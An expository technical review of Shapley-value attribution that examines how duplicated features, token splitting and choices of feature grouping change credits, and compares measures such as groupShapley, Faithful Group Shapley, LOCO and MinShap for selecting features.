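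Language models process text as tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. Delaunay (2026) notes in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 may become several tokens. The paper explains models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Its main analysis treats words as players, because people reason in words, and a secondary one uses tokens.

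Splitting a reading into several tokens can change its total credit. Suppose the model reacts only if the text contains both the label "BP" and the complete reading. If each is one player, each receives half the credit. If the reading is split into three tokens, all necessary, there are four necessary players, and the reading's tokens together receive 3/4. Adding exact copies of the reading would instead lower its total credit.

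Researchers often score whole sentences by combining token scores, but their methods differ. *TokenShapley* (2025) adds up the signed values. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a version of the same method that replaces negative values with zero before adding. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token attributions, though these need not be Shapley values.

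| Sentence | Token credits | Signed sum | Sum without negatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Second | 4, −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The first sentence ranks higher only by signed sum. The choice of sum can also affect conclusions about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* counts a passage as actively shaping the answer if it has at least an equal share of the total score, which is one half when there are two passages. The second sentence passes with 4/7 when negative values count as zero. With signed sums, it has 2/5 and the first sentence passes instead.

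The same difficulty arises when comparing images with text. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) measures how much a model relies on each by adding up the absolute credits of its patches or tokens. It uses more and smaller image patches when the text is longer, and 16 patches in most experiments. Their later paper, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), says this ensures "fair payout" between the two. Adjusting the patches balances the number of players, but it also lets the length of a caption influence the image's share. For example, splitting a patch with a credit of 1 into two patches with credits of 3 and −2 raises its absolute credit from 1 to 5.

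Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treat each video frame and each word as a player. They worry that a long video could dominate through many small credits, so they report the video's share of all absolute credit and also compare the average absolute credit of a frame with the averages for words in the question and in the possible answers.

The two measures can disagree sharply. On 50 questions from EgoSchema, a test about first-person videos, the model VideoLLaMA3 received up to 180 frames, and video had 30% of the total credit but 14% by the per-player measure. For InternVideo, an older model that received 10 frames, video had 20% of the total credit but 51% by the per-player measure.

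Pollard and Wray present their scores as independent of a video's length, but near-duplicate frames dilute the average credit per frame. Suppose six frames and four words receive 1 each. Video has 60% of the total credit and 50% by the per-player measure, which compares the average per frame with the average per word. If we replace each frame with ten near-copies that share its credit, video still has 60% of the total, but its per-player share falls to 9%.

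They also tested the model with an entire input removed. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70% of the EgoSchema questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points without the video and by 6 without the question. The video also has more total credit than the question (30% against 14%), but less by the per-player measure (14% against 40%). This is modest evidence for the totals, because the test used only 50 questions and the credits explain the model's scores for answers, not its accuracy. But the result of removing a whole input does not depend on how many frames or words the analyst counts as players.

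## Does grouping features solve the problem?

Grouping solves part of the problem. If an analyst treats all the columns that carry the same information as one player, the number of columns no longer affects any player's credit. But the analyst still has to choose the groups, and that choice can change the credits as much as copying a column does.

### Two ways to score a group

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compare two procedures. One calculates a Shapley value for every feature and adds up the values within each group. The summed group credit of group G_i is

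$$\phi_{\text{post-}G_i}=\sum_{j\in G_i}\phi_j$$

The other procedure, which they call groupShapley, treats each group as one player, so all its features enter and leave coalitions together. If there are g groups, group G_i receives

$$\phi_{G_i}=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{G_i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup G_i)-v(T)\bigr]$$

where 𝒢 is the set of all groups, T is any collection of the other groups, and |T| counts groups, not features. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features, so the credits satisfy Shapley's axioms for groups.

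The two procedures give different answers when a group contains copies. Suppose a and a′ are copies and b is another feature.

| Game | Each copy's own credit | Summed credit of a and a′ | Credit of a and a′ as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three suffices | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| b and either copy are necessary | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Without the copy, a would receive 1/2 in both games. Treating any number of copies as one player gives that same credit, because together they are worth the same as a alone in every coalition. Adding up the copies' separate credits instead gives a total that changes with the number of copies, as in the formula for m copies.

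Treating a group as one player also removes the effect of one-hot encoding. In the earlier example with region and employment, the three region columns receive 12 when grouped, the same as region received as a single column.

Grouping also makes credits more stable across retrained models. If X₁ and X₂ are near-copies, the models 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ and 0.3X₁ + 0.7X₂ rank them in opposite orders, but both give the pair a credit of 1 when x₁ = x₂ = 1. With grouped features, the interventional value function also takes both values from the same row, so it never creates an input in which two copies have mismatched values.

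### When the two procedures agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two procedures give identical results when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Features within a group may depend on each other and interact in any way.

Under these conditions, knowing the features in one group provides no information about the rest of the prediction. A group G with its own function f_G therefore adds f_G(x_G) − E[f_G(X_G)] whichever groups come before it, so this is its credit when treated as one player. The individual features' credits are the Shapley values of a smaller game that involves only f_G. By efficiency, they add up to the same amount.

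The proof uses the conditional value function. With the interventional value function, the first condition is enough, because the values it fills in for one group don't depend on the known values in another.

Jullum and colleagues note that real data rarely meet both conditions, but that the procedures can agree even when the conditions fail. The simple games from the first section, in which every member of some set is necessary, show when they agree. Suppose the set contains two features from one group and one from another. Summing gives the first group 2/3, while treating each group as one player gives it 1/2. If the set contains one feature from each group, both procedures give 1/2. In these games, the procedures disagree only when some contributing groups have more features in the set than others.

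With three features b, c and d, and with c and d in one group, only the simple game that needs all three matters. If the empty set is worth 0, its weight is

$$w=v(bcd)-v(bc)-v(bd)-v(cd)+v(b)+v(c)+v(d)$$

and the summed credit of c and d exceeds their credit as one player by w/6. When any one feature suffices, w is 1 and summing gives more. When b and either copy are necessary, w is −1 and summing gives less.

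### How far apart are they in practice?

Jullum and colleagues simulated ten jointly normal features and gave every pair the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. They divided the features either into three groups, of four, four and two features, or into five groups of two. Over 100 test cases, they measured the average absolute difference between the sum of the credits of a group's features and the credit the group received as a single player.

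With linear models, the difference grew as the correlation increased, and it was larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that summed credits vary more when groups contain more features. The unequal group sizes may also contribute. Adding products of features from different groups did not create a difference by itself. With independent features, this result is expected from the simple games, because each product involves one feature from each of two groups.

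They then replaced the linear terms with cosines and the products with more complicated interactions between pairs of features. The results resembled those for linear models when there were no interactions across groups, but when there were, the difference was large even if the features were independent.

This last result is puzzling because each interaction still involves only two features, so the exact credits under the two procedures must be equal if all the features are independent. The most likely explanation is estimation error, since Jullum and colleagues approximated each expected prediction with 1,000 random draws, and the squared terms in these interactions make such averages noisy. The result is therefore weak evidence that nonlinear interactions make the two procedures give different credits.

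A final simulation fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The two procedures gave nearly the same results when features in different groups were weakly correlated. Strong correlation within groups, a common reason for grouping, therefore does not by itself make the choice of procedure important.

The simulations measure how much the two procedures disagree, so they can't show which is better. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing, since it takes longer and does not produce proper Shapley values for the groups. The argument about computing time is persuasive, because with 50 features and five groups, treating groups as players reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. The other argument assumes that groups are the right players. Summed credits also come from proper Shapley values, but for a game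 in which the players are features.

### An example from car insurance

Jullum and colleagues applied groupShapley to 10,302 car insurance records with 23 features. A random forest predicted the probability that a customer had made a claim, which averaged 0.273. They sorted the features into personal information, driving record and car information, then explained the predictions for four customers.

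For a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work and had two children who also drove, personal information raised the predicted probability more than anything else. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the main factor was his driving record. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted probability, but his record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it. For a 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no previous claims, all three groups lowered the prediction.

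These explanations are much easier to read than 23 separate credits, but they don't show how much each feature in a group contributed. Jullum and colleagues attribute the single mother's result to her commute and her young drivers. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the credit for personal information, because that group also includes her income, education, job and marital status. Gender is in the same group, so a regulator could not tell from these credits whether it had affected anyone's prediction.

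Opposite effects within a group can also cancel each other out. The woman with the minivan drove 42 miles to work, which may have raised her predicted probability even though her personal information as a whole lowered it.

### Who chooses the groups?

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by type or by statistical dependence. In a house-price model, grouping by type might put features of the building in one group and features of its location in another. Grouping by dependence uses a clustering algorithm to put strongly correlated features together, which limits attribution dilution. They say there is no "gold standard" and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative.

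Groups based on type are easy to name, but they can separate features that carry the same information. In the insurance data, income and home value are in the personal information group, while car value is in another. If wealthier customers own more expensive cars, features in the two groups are correlated.

Grouping features by dependence requires choosing how strong a correlation must be for features to share a group. Suppose a model's prediction is the value of feature A. Two other features, B and B′, each have a correlation of 0.8 with A, and their correlation with each other is 0.99. All three features are standardised, jointly normal and equal to 1 in the case being explained. The conditional value function gives these credits.

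| Minimum correlation within a group | Players | Credit to A | Total credit to B and B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | A, B and B′ separately | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | A, and B with B′ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | All three as one player | Part of a group credit of 1 | Part of the same group credit |

At the strictest threshold, B and B′ together receive more credit than A, although the model uses neither. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 gives A the larger share. At 0.7, there is no division of credit left to report. Reporting only one of these results hides how much it depends on the threshold.

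Leaving a near-copy outside its group brings back part of the original problem. Suppose b and its three copies, c, d and e, are each sufficient alone. If all three copies form one group, that group receives 1/2 of the credit. If the group contains only c and d, then b, e and the group are interchangeable players, and the group receives 1/3.

A group's credit also depends on how the analyst divides the other features. Suppose an auditor is examining a sensitive feature, and every feature is necessary for the prediction. The sensitive feature receives 1/2 of the credit if all the others form one group, but only 1/10 if they form nine groups. A company could therefore make the feature look less important without changing the model, the data or how the sensitive feature is grouped.

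The same issue arises with time series. Jullum and colleagues suggest cutting a series into chunks and treating each chunk as a player. The number of chunks can then change the credit that every other feature in the model receives, much as the number of patches can with an image.

### Splitting and merging groups

Splitting a group can raise its total credit even when it contains no copies. In Burnat and Davidson's earlier example, a seller raised her share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting her dataset into two necessary parts. Splitting a group of two necessary features has the same effect.

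Conversely, two of three necessary players lose credit by merging. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) recounts his observation that players in simple bargaining problems weaken their position by joining forces. This happens under every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. If all the players are necessary, these two axioms divide the payoff equally among them, so merging two of three players reduces their combined share from two thirds to half.

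One explanation, which Besner attributes to Chae and Heidhues, is that the merged players exchange several "rights to talk" for a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, interprets the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In his example, players 1 and 2 consider bargaining together against player 3. Alone, players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each and player 3 is worth 2.69. Player 3 is worth 3.88 together with either of the others, and all three together are worth 5.19.

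| Value of players 1 and 2 together | Their total if separate | Their total if merged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.25 |

Merging raises the pair's total credit in the first case and lowers it in the second. The total before merging minus the total after merging again equals w/6, with w = −0.375 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Vidal-Puga calculates the merged totals with the Owen value, a rule that divides credit first among groups and then within them.

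Vidal-Puga's solution gives larger groups more chances to make proposals, so members keep their say in the bargaining. Merging then benefits the pair in both cases. This makes sense for people who form a union, but it would not help with duplicated features, because a group's credit would again depend on how many columns it contains.

Besner identifies a case in which merging two players doesn't affect how credit is split. Two players are "disjointly productive" if each makes the same marginal contribution whether or not the other is present. The merged player then receives the sum of their separate credits, and no other player's credit changes. Copies of a feature usually violate this condition, so an analyst can't rely on this result for the features that most need grouping.

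### Faithful Group Shapley

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies markets in which each company contributes a dataset and is paid for the dataset's effect on a model's performance. If the market treats each dataset as one player, a company can collect more by dividing its data among subsidiaries. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack.

They prove that the attack pays on average when all the data come from the same distribution and the model's expected performance U(s), after training on s data points, satisfies

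$$U(s+3)-3U(s+2)+3U(s+1)-U(s)>0$$

If U(0) = 0, setting s = 0 gives the weight w for three players who each contribute one data point. For a model that keeps improving with diminishing returns, the condition means that the gains shrink more and more slowly, which is common in machine learning.

For example, suppose one, two and three equal batches of data give a model a performance of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A company with two batches competes against a company with one. If the larger company registers as one player, it receives 0.563, the average of 0.75 (if it arrives first) and 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375 (if it arrives second). If it registers its batches separately, it receives two thirds of 0.875, or 0.583.

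To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add an axiom called faithfulness. It requires a group's credit to stay the same however the data outside the group are divided. They combine it with versions of Shapley's axioms that take account of the individual members of each group. The only rule that satisfies all of these axioms is the sum of the members' Shapley values:

$$\text{FGSV}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i$$

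This is the summed group credit that Jullum and colleagues advise against.

No other rule satisfies the axioms. When every data point is its own group, the axioms give each point its ordinary Shapley value. If we then combine only the points in G, faithfulness keeps the other points' credits the same, so by efficiency G must receive the sum of its members' Shapley values. Faithfulness also keeps G's credit the same if the other points form larger groups.

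Lee and colleagues tested both rules on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They calculated each brand's share of the royalties for generated images of a particular brand's logo, then split Google's 30 training images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When each group was treated as one player, the split substantially increased Google's and Sprite's shares. Both received more than Vodafone even for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". With summed credits, the shares remained stable.

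Another experiment trained a model on records from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression. It grouped the patients in seven ways, using different combinations of sex, age and body mass index, then compared the total contributions of young, middle-aged and old patients. When each group counted as one player in the Shapley calculation, each age category ranked first under at least one grouping. When individual patients' credits were summed instead, the young patients always ranked first.

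The summed credits are stable by construction, because regrouping cannot change the credits being added. The experiments show that treating each group as one player can produce changes large enough to reverse conclusions.

Adding up separately estimated credits can be slow and inaccurate for large groups, so Lee and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the total directly. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of performance evaluations this method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points. They found that for existing methods, it grows closer to the square of the number of data points.

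### What carries over from data to features

Splitting a group of features can also raise its credit, but the condition that Lee and colleagues use is harder to apply to features. Their data all come from one distribution, so they can describe expected performance by the amount of data alone. Features are not interchangeable in this way because some are redundant and others complementary, so splitting a group can raise or lower its total.

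The argument for summing carries over to features because it uses only players, groups and axioms. An analyst who wants credits that satisfy these axioms and do not depend on how the other features are grouped must add up the individual Shapley values. But those values change when someone copies a column. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for data, where a company can gain by duplicating another's valuable records. They suggest removing duplicates first, but regard a general defence against both copying and splitting as an open problem.

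Faithfulness is also less convincing for features. It prevents regrouping from changing the credits by fixing the individual players, which may be reasonable if each player is one photograph or one patient. With features, deciding what counts as an individual player is often the original problem. The same region can be encoded as one column or three, and nothing about the region makes either encoding more basic.

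Treating the group as one player therefore seems better when its columns are copies or encodings of a single feature. Summing the columns' separate attributions is more defensible when each column is a meaningful player and the groups only make a long list easier to read. In either case, it helps to report which features were grouped and to repeat the calculation with other reasonable groups to see how much the conclusion depends on the grouping.

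### Software and a simpler group score

Jullum and colleagues implemented groupShapley in the R package shapr, though in February 2021 it was available only in the development version. The method can use feature groups based on type or dependence, but it does not determine which grouping is right.

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a faster group score called BlockCIR, which does not use Shapley values. It measures whether the features in a group tend to rise and fall with the model's output. For each case i and feature j, the method subtracts a typical value from both the feature and the output, then multiplies the results to get p_ij. The product is positive when both are above or both are below their typical values. The score for group G is

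$$\text{CIR}(G)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in G}p_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_{j\in G}|p_{ij}|}\right)$$

The score equals 1 if all the products are positive, 0 if all are negative, and 1/2 if the positive and negative products cancel. A low score can therefore indicate a strong negative relationship rather than an unimportant group.

A group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them, however much the features complement one another. If a group contains only one feature, copying it doubles both the weighted sum of scores and the sum of weights, which leaves the group's score unchanged. In a group of different features, copying one gives it more influence over the score, as does measuring it in smaller units, such as centimetres instead of metres.

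Sengupta and colleagues let the analyst group features using subject knowledge, a clustering algorithm or the model's structure. On a dataset of correlated simulated genes, they report that group scores reduced double counting and largely preserved the top features. In a separate speed test, the version for single features took 0.17 seconds, compared with 24.89 for SHAP. They warn that the method measures association, not causation, and performs poorly on nonlinear relationships. It may be useful for quickly surveying a large dataset, but its scores do not divide a prediction among the groups.

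## Can Shapley values be used to decide which features to keep?

Feature selection means choosing which columns to train a model on, for example to reduce the computation it needs or make it easier to understand. A simple method is to rank the columns by Shapley value and keep the top few, or all those above a cut-off. This can go wrong because a Shapley value averages a column's contributions over all the orders in which columns can be added, while whether a column is worth keeping depends on what it adds to the others the analyst keeps.

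### Dropping a strong signal and keeping a useless one

In Catav and colleagues' example, four copies of f1, the most informative feature, receive 0.148 bits of credit each, while f2 and f3 receive 0.182 each. A cut-off of 0.15 therefore drops every copy of f1. The two remaining features together provide 0.204 of the 0.954 bits available, whereas f1 and f2 would provide 0.704. With only one copy of f1, all three features would pass the cut-off.

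Keeping the top three columns would avoid the loss here, because the third-ranked column is a copy of f1. But repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked column and recalculating makes things worse. After the first removal, the three remaining copies of f1 get 0.200 each, while f2 and f3 get 0.177 each, so f2 and f3 are removed next. The analyst is left with three copies of f1, which together carry 0.549 bits, although f2, f3 and one copy of f1 would have carried all 0.954.

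A feature can also have a positive Shapley value when it adds no information beyond the other features. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) describe a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1, so X₃ alone explains 3 of the 4 units of variance in Y. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ don't help predict Y. But their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, so the two redundant features receive 39% of the credit.

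### Which axioms cause the trouble?

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee good feature selection and sometimes work against it. Its first example is a taxi ride. Players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home, and the fares to the three homes are 3, 7 and 10. A coalition is worth the fare to its most distant home. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, so players 1 and 2 get credit even though player 3 alone is worth 10 and adding them does not increase that value.

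Fryer and colleagues trace this failure to efficiency and additivity, which make the Shapley value an average over all coalitions, including ones without the dominant player. The ranking is correct in this example, since player 3 comes first, but the positive credits of players 1 and 2 don't justify keeping them.

Efficiency causes another problem when each feature carries a penalty, because the credits must add up to the value of the full set, which may be lower than the value of a smaller one. Suppose a feature is worth 10, a second copy adds nothing, and the penalty is 1 per feature. Either copy alone is worth 9 and both together are worth 8, so each receives a credit of 4. Someone who keeps every feature with positive credit will keep both and get 8 instead of 9. Fryer and colleagues point out that an exact Shapley calculation has already evaluated every subset, so the analyst could pick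 the best one.

In their other toy example, one player holds a secret that raises any team's payoff to the maximum but is worthless alone.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2, or 3, or both | 7 |
| 1 with 2, with 3, or with both | 10 |

The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. The two highest-ranked players, 2 and 3, are worth 7 together, but player 1 with either of them is worth 10. Fryer and colleagues attribute this to an axiom called balanced contributions, which can replace the symmetry, null player and additivity axioms. It requires any two players to gain equally from each other's presence. As a result, contributions to very small teams get a lot of weight, which lowers player 1's Shapley value because player 1 adds nothing alone. If we averaged only over the orders in which a player joins second or third, player 1 would receive 3 and the others 2.5 each.

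Players 2 and 3 in this example are also copies. Copying pushed a strong signal below the cut-off in the f1 example, but here the copies are strong enough to fill both places and exclude a feature that complements them. Symmetry contributes to both errors because it gives copies equal credit when only one of them is worth keeping.

### SHAP and SAGE in simulations

Fryer and colleagues then tested the mean absolute SHAP value and SAGE, the Shapley method based on prediction error, on data whose structure they knew.

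| Simulation | Features to keep | Shapley value of the fit | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sum | X₁, X₂, X₃, not Z | Z 0.26, others 0.16 | Z 1.4, others 1.1 | Z 1, others 4 |
| Noisy code | X₂, X₃, not X₁ | X₁ 0.22, others 0.09 | 1.43, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.0003, 0.0797, 0.0787 |
| Secret holder | X₁ and one other | 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.97, 1.52, 1.48 | 4.6, 5.8, 5.9 |

In the first simulation, Y is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and Z is the same sum with different noise. Z is the best single predictor of Y, with an R² of 0.56, but it adds nothing once the three features are known. Selecting the top three predictors by Shapley value keeps Z and two of the features, which gives an R² of 0.625, compared with 0.75 for the three features that generate Y.

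In the second example, the outcome depends on the combination of two binary features, X₂ and X₃. X₁ takes four values, each of which usually corresponds to one combination. X₂ or X₃ alone raises the best possible accuracy only from 50% to 52.5%, while X₁ alone raises it to 82%. X₂ and X₃ together reach 90%, and adding X₁ to them does not improve accuracy. X₁ still gets the highest Shapley value because it is useful in small coalitions that do not contain both X₂ and X₃.

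SAGE ranks the features correctly in both simulations, but apparently because of the value function used. In the first simulation, conditional SAGE values are the R² credits multiplied by 16, the variance of Y. They would be 4.1 for Z and 2.6 for each of the others, the same wrong ranking as before. The interventional value function, applied to a model that ignores Z, would give 0 to Z and 4 to each of the others, which is close to what Fryer and colleagues report. SHAP's failure is harder to explain, because an interventional calculation should also give Z little credit if the model barely uses it. TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode, which tends to favour the best single predictor, may be responsible.

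In the third simulation, X₁ matters only because it changes the effects of X₂ and X₃. Every method ranks it last, even though the best pair of features includes it. But that pair scores only 0.34, compared with 1.52 for all three features, so few analysts would keep just two. Across 6,561 combinations of effect sizes, the failure occurred only in narrow bands where the interactions were slightly stronger than the separate effects. The simulations therefore prove that the problem can occur, but don't show how often it does in practice.

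### Leaving one feature out

A more direct test is to remove a feature, retrain the model and see how much worse it predicts. This is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. For squared error,

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

where μ is the best prediction from all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without feature j. LOCO is feature j's marginal contribution when it arrives last. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) note in *Feature Importance* that a Shapley value with prediction error as the payoff is a weighted average of such scores over smaller models.

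LOCO correctly gives zero to X₁ and X₂ in the chain, and to Z in the noisy sum. But it also gives zero to each of two perfect copies, because either one can replace the other. If we use bits instead of squared error in the f1 example, every copy of f1 scores 0, while f2 and f3 score 0.250 each. Dropping every column that scores 0 would again discard f1 entirely.

A LOCO score of zero justifies removing a column as long as the others stay. An analyst who removes one zero-scoring column at a time and recalculates after each removal will discard three copies of f1. The last copy then scores 0.750, the highest of the three remaining features, and the selected set keeps all 0.954 bits. Scoring the copies as a group also works, because removing all four together gives a score of 0.750.

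### Correlation distortion

Verdinelli and Wasserman raise a different objection to LOCO, which is that a feature's score is affected by its correlation with other features. They call this effect "correlation distortion". In a linear model, the LOCO score of a feature with weight β is β² times the variance in that feature that the other features cannot predict. If two standardised features have correlation r, this is β²(1 − r²), which is only 0.19β² for r = 0.9. A user may therefore conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on a feature even when β is large.

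Verdinelli and Wasserman dispute some researchers' claim that Shapley values solve this problem by sharing credit among correlated features. They test the claim by examining how much importance X₁ receives in the model Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d plus noise, where each feature has a variance of 1.

| Weights | Features | LOCO for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
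| Only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| X₁ doesn't matter (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ doesn't matter (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

Verdinelli and Wasserman give the last entry as γ²d². That cannot be right, because all the features together explain a variance of only γ²(d − 1)², which the d identical columns must share equally. They are still right that X₁ can receive substantial credit for an outcome that does not depend on it.

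The rows with identical features need some caution, because no dataset can show which of the identical columns has the weight. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this and say that the importance of such a feature cannot be estimated. They prefer that answer to giving every column a small Shapley value, which would suggest that none of them matters.

Their preferred correction divides the LOCO score by the variance that the other features cannot predict:

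$$\psi(j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(X)-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j-\nu_j(X))^2\bigr]}$$

where ν_j is the best prediction of X_j from the other features. In a linear model this equals β² whatever the correlation, unless X_j is perfectly predictable, in which case it is 0/0. In nonlinear models, some distortion remains.

A stronger correction, decorrelated LOCO, calculates the score X_j would have if X_j were independent of the other features. Like the interventional value function, this requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on a feature W, and another feature was close to 3W². Decorrelated LOCO badly underestimated W's importance because many of the required combinations were missing from the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend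 the simpler normalised score.

Even that score depends on a good model. In a simulation with 21 equally correlated features, standard random forests increasingly underestimated a feature's importance as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely removed the error.

Neither correction is designed for choosing columns. If two standardised features have equal weights β and a correlation of 0.99, the normalised score is β² for both, but dropping either would add only 0.02β² to the squared error. Verdinelli and Wasserman want to remove the distortion caused by correlation, but an analyst needs the information about correlation to decide which columns to drop.

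### MinShap: taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti keep the Shapley value's many orders of arrival but take a feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of its average:

$$\phi_j^{(\min)}=\min_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In the chain, this gives 0 to X₁, 0 to X₂ and 1 to X₃, so only X₃ survives.

MinShap assumes null monotonicity, which means that if a feature adds nothing to a coalition, it also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing that one. A feature's minimum is then zero exactly when its LOCO score is zero. With exact values, MinShap therefore selects the same features as LOCO and, like LOCO, gives zero to both features when they are perfect copies of each other.

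Null monotonicity fails when features are useful only in combination. In the earlier game where A and B are both necessary, each adds nothing alone, so MinShap gives both zero even though removing either one loses value. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases for prediction problems by assuming that exact cancellation never makes features statistically unrelated to the outcome. They also assume that the outcome does not cause any feature.

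They claim that null monotonicity follows from these two assumptions, but there is a counterexample. Suppose X₁ and X₃ are independent, X₂ is their sum plus noise, and Y depends only on X₃. X₁ alone gives no information about Y, but once X₂ is known, X₁ helps to work out X₃ and so to predict Y. The method still gives the right answer, because X₁'s minimum is zero and X₁ is redundant once both X₂ and X₃ are known. The same two assumptions ensure a right answer more generally if the data include all the relevant common causes. Direct causes of Y then always add something, and every other feature adds nothing once all the direct causes are known.

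In practice, MinShap samples K random orders, retrains the model as each feature is added, and keeps a feature if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Zheng and Raskutti set the threshold so that the probability of keeping a redundant feature is below a chosen level α, provided K is large enough. For this to work, at least one sampled order must place the redundant feature after the relevant features that make it redundant. With eight relevant features, each order does so with a probability of at least 1/9, so the chance that at least one order does is at least 99.7% for 50 orders but may be only 85% for 16. The proof leaves out the cases in which no order does, so the guarantee is doubtful when K is small.

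### How well does MinShap work?

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, the Lasso and the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which tests whether a feature is still correlated with the outcome after adjusting both for the other features. They simulated four kinds of outcome with 20 features and 3,000 cases, using XGBoost and 50 orders. MinShap was more accurate overall than the other three. LOCO kept too many irrelevant features, and GCM missed too many relevant ones.

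MinShap's selections were also more stable than LOCO's. Stability was measured as the number of features selected in both of two simulations, divided by the number selected in either. The average ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and from 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. Much of this advantage may come from repeating the test. When Zheng and Raskutti ran LOCO on many random halves of the data and kept the features it selected at least 80% of the time, its range rose to 0.72 to 1.00. This repeated version performed about as well as MinShap on three of the four outcomes but took much longer to run.

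MinShap can discard useful features because a feature must pass in every sampled order. It did worse than LOCO and GCM with small samples, and its performance fell as the number of relevant features grew. Zheng and Raskutti offer versions that require a feature to pass in only some of the orders.

The results on real data also suggest that MinShap is too strict.

| Data and model | MinShap: features, error | LOCO: features, error | GCM: features, error |
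|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, XGBoost | 4, 0.405 | 4, 0.403 | 6, 0.404 |
| California house prices, XGBoost | 4, 0.328 | 7, 0.326 | 7, 0.326 |
| California house prices, random forest | 3, 0.346 | 7, 0.320 | 7, 0.316 |
| Diabetes progression, XGBoost | 2, 3,455 | 4, 3,311 | 4, 3,228 |

Errors are mean squared errors on held-out data. For house prices with XGBoost, MinShap used three fewer features than LOCO or GCM with almost no increase in error. With a random forest, it kept only latitude, longitude and median income, and its error was 9% higher than GCM's. The extra features that LOCO and GCM select clearly helped in this case, although Zheng and Raskutti describe them as less significant.

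### Matching the measure to the question

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that any importance score should, at minimum, be zero exactly when a feature provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. They also sort existing measures by the quantity each one estimates.

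| What the analyst wants to know | Suitable measure | Score for a feature that adds nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy would we lose without this feature? | LOCO | Zero |
| How well does the feature predict on its own? | Leave-one-covariate-in | Can be positive |
| What does it contribute on average over all orders? | Conditional SAGE | Can be positive |
| How much does an accurate model rely on it? | Interventional SAGE, permutation importance | Zero |
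| How much would it matter if it were independent of the others? | Decorrelated LOCO | Zero |

Permutation importance shuffles one column's values across rows and measures how much the model's error increases. Conditional feature importance, a variant, instead redraws the column's values from their distribution given the other columns. For squared error, this variant equals twice the LOCO score, so an analyst can estimate LOCO without retraining the model.

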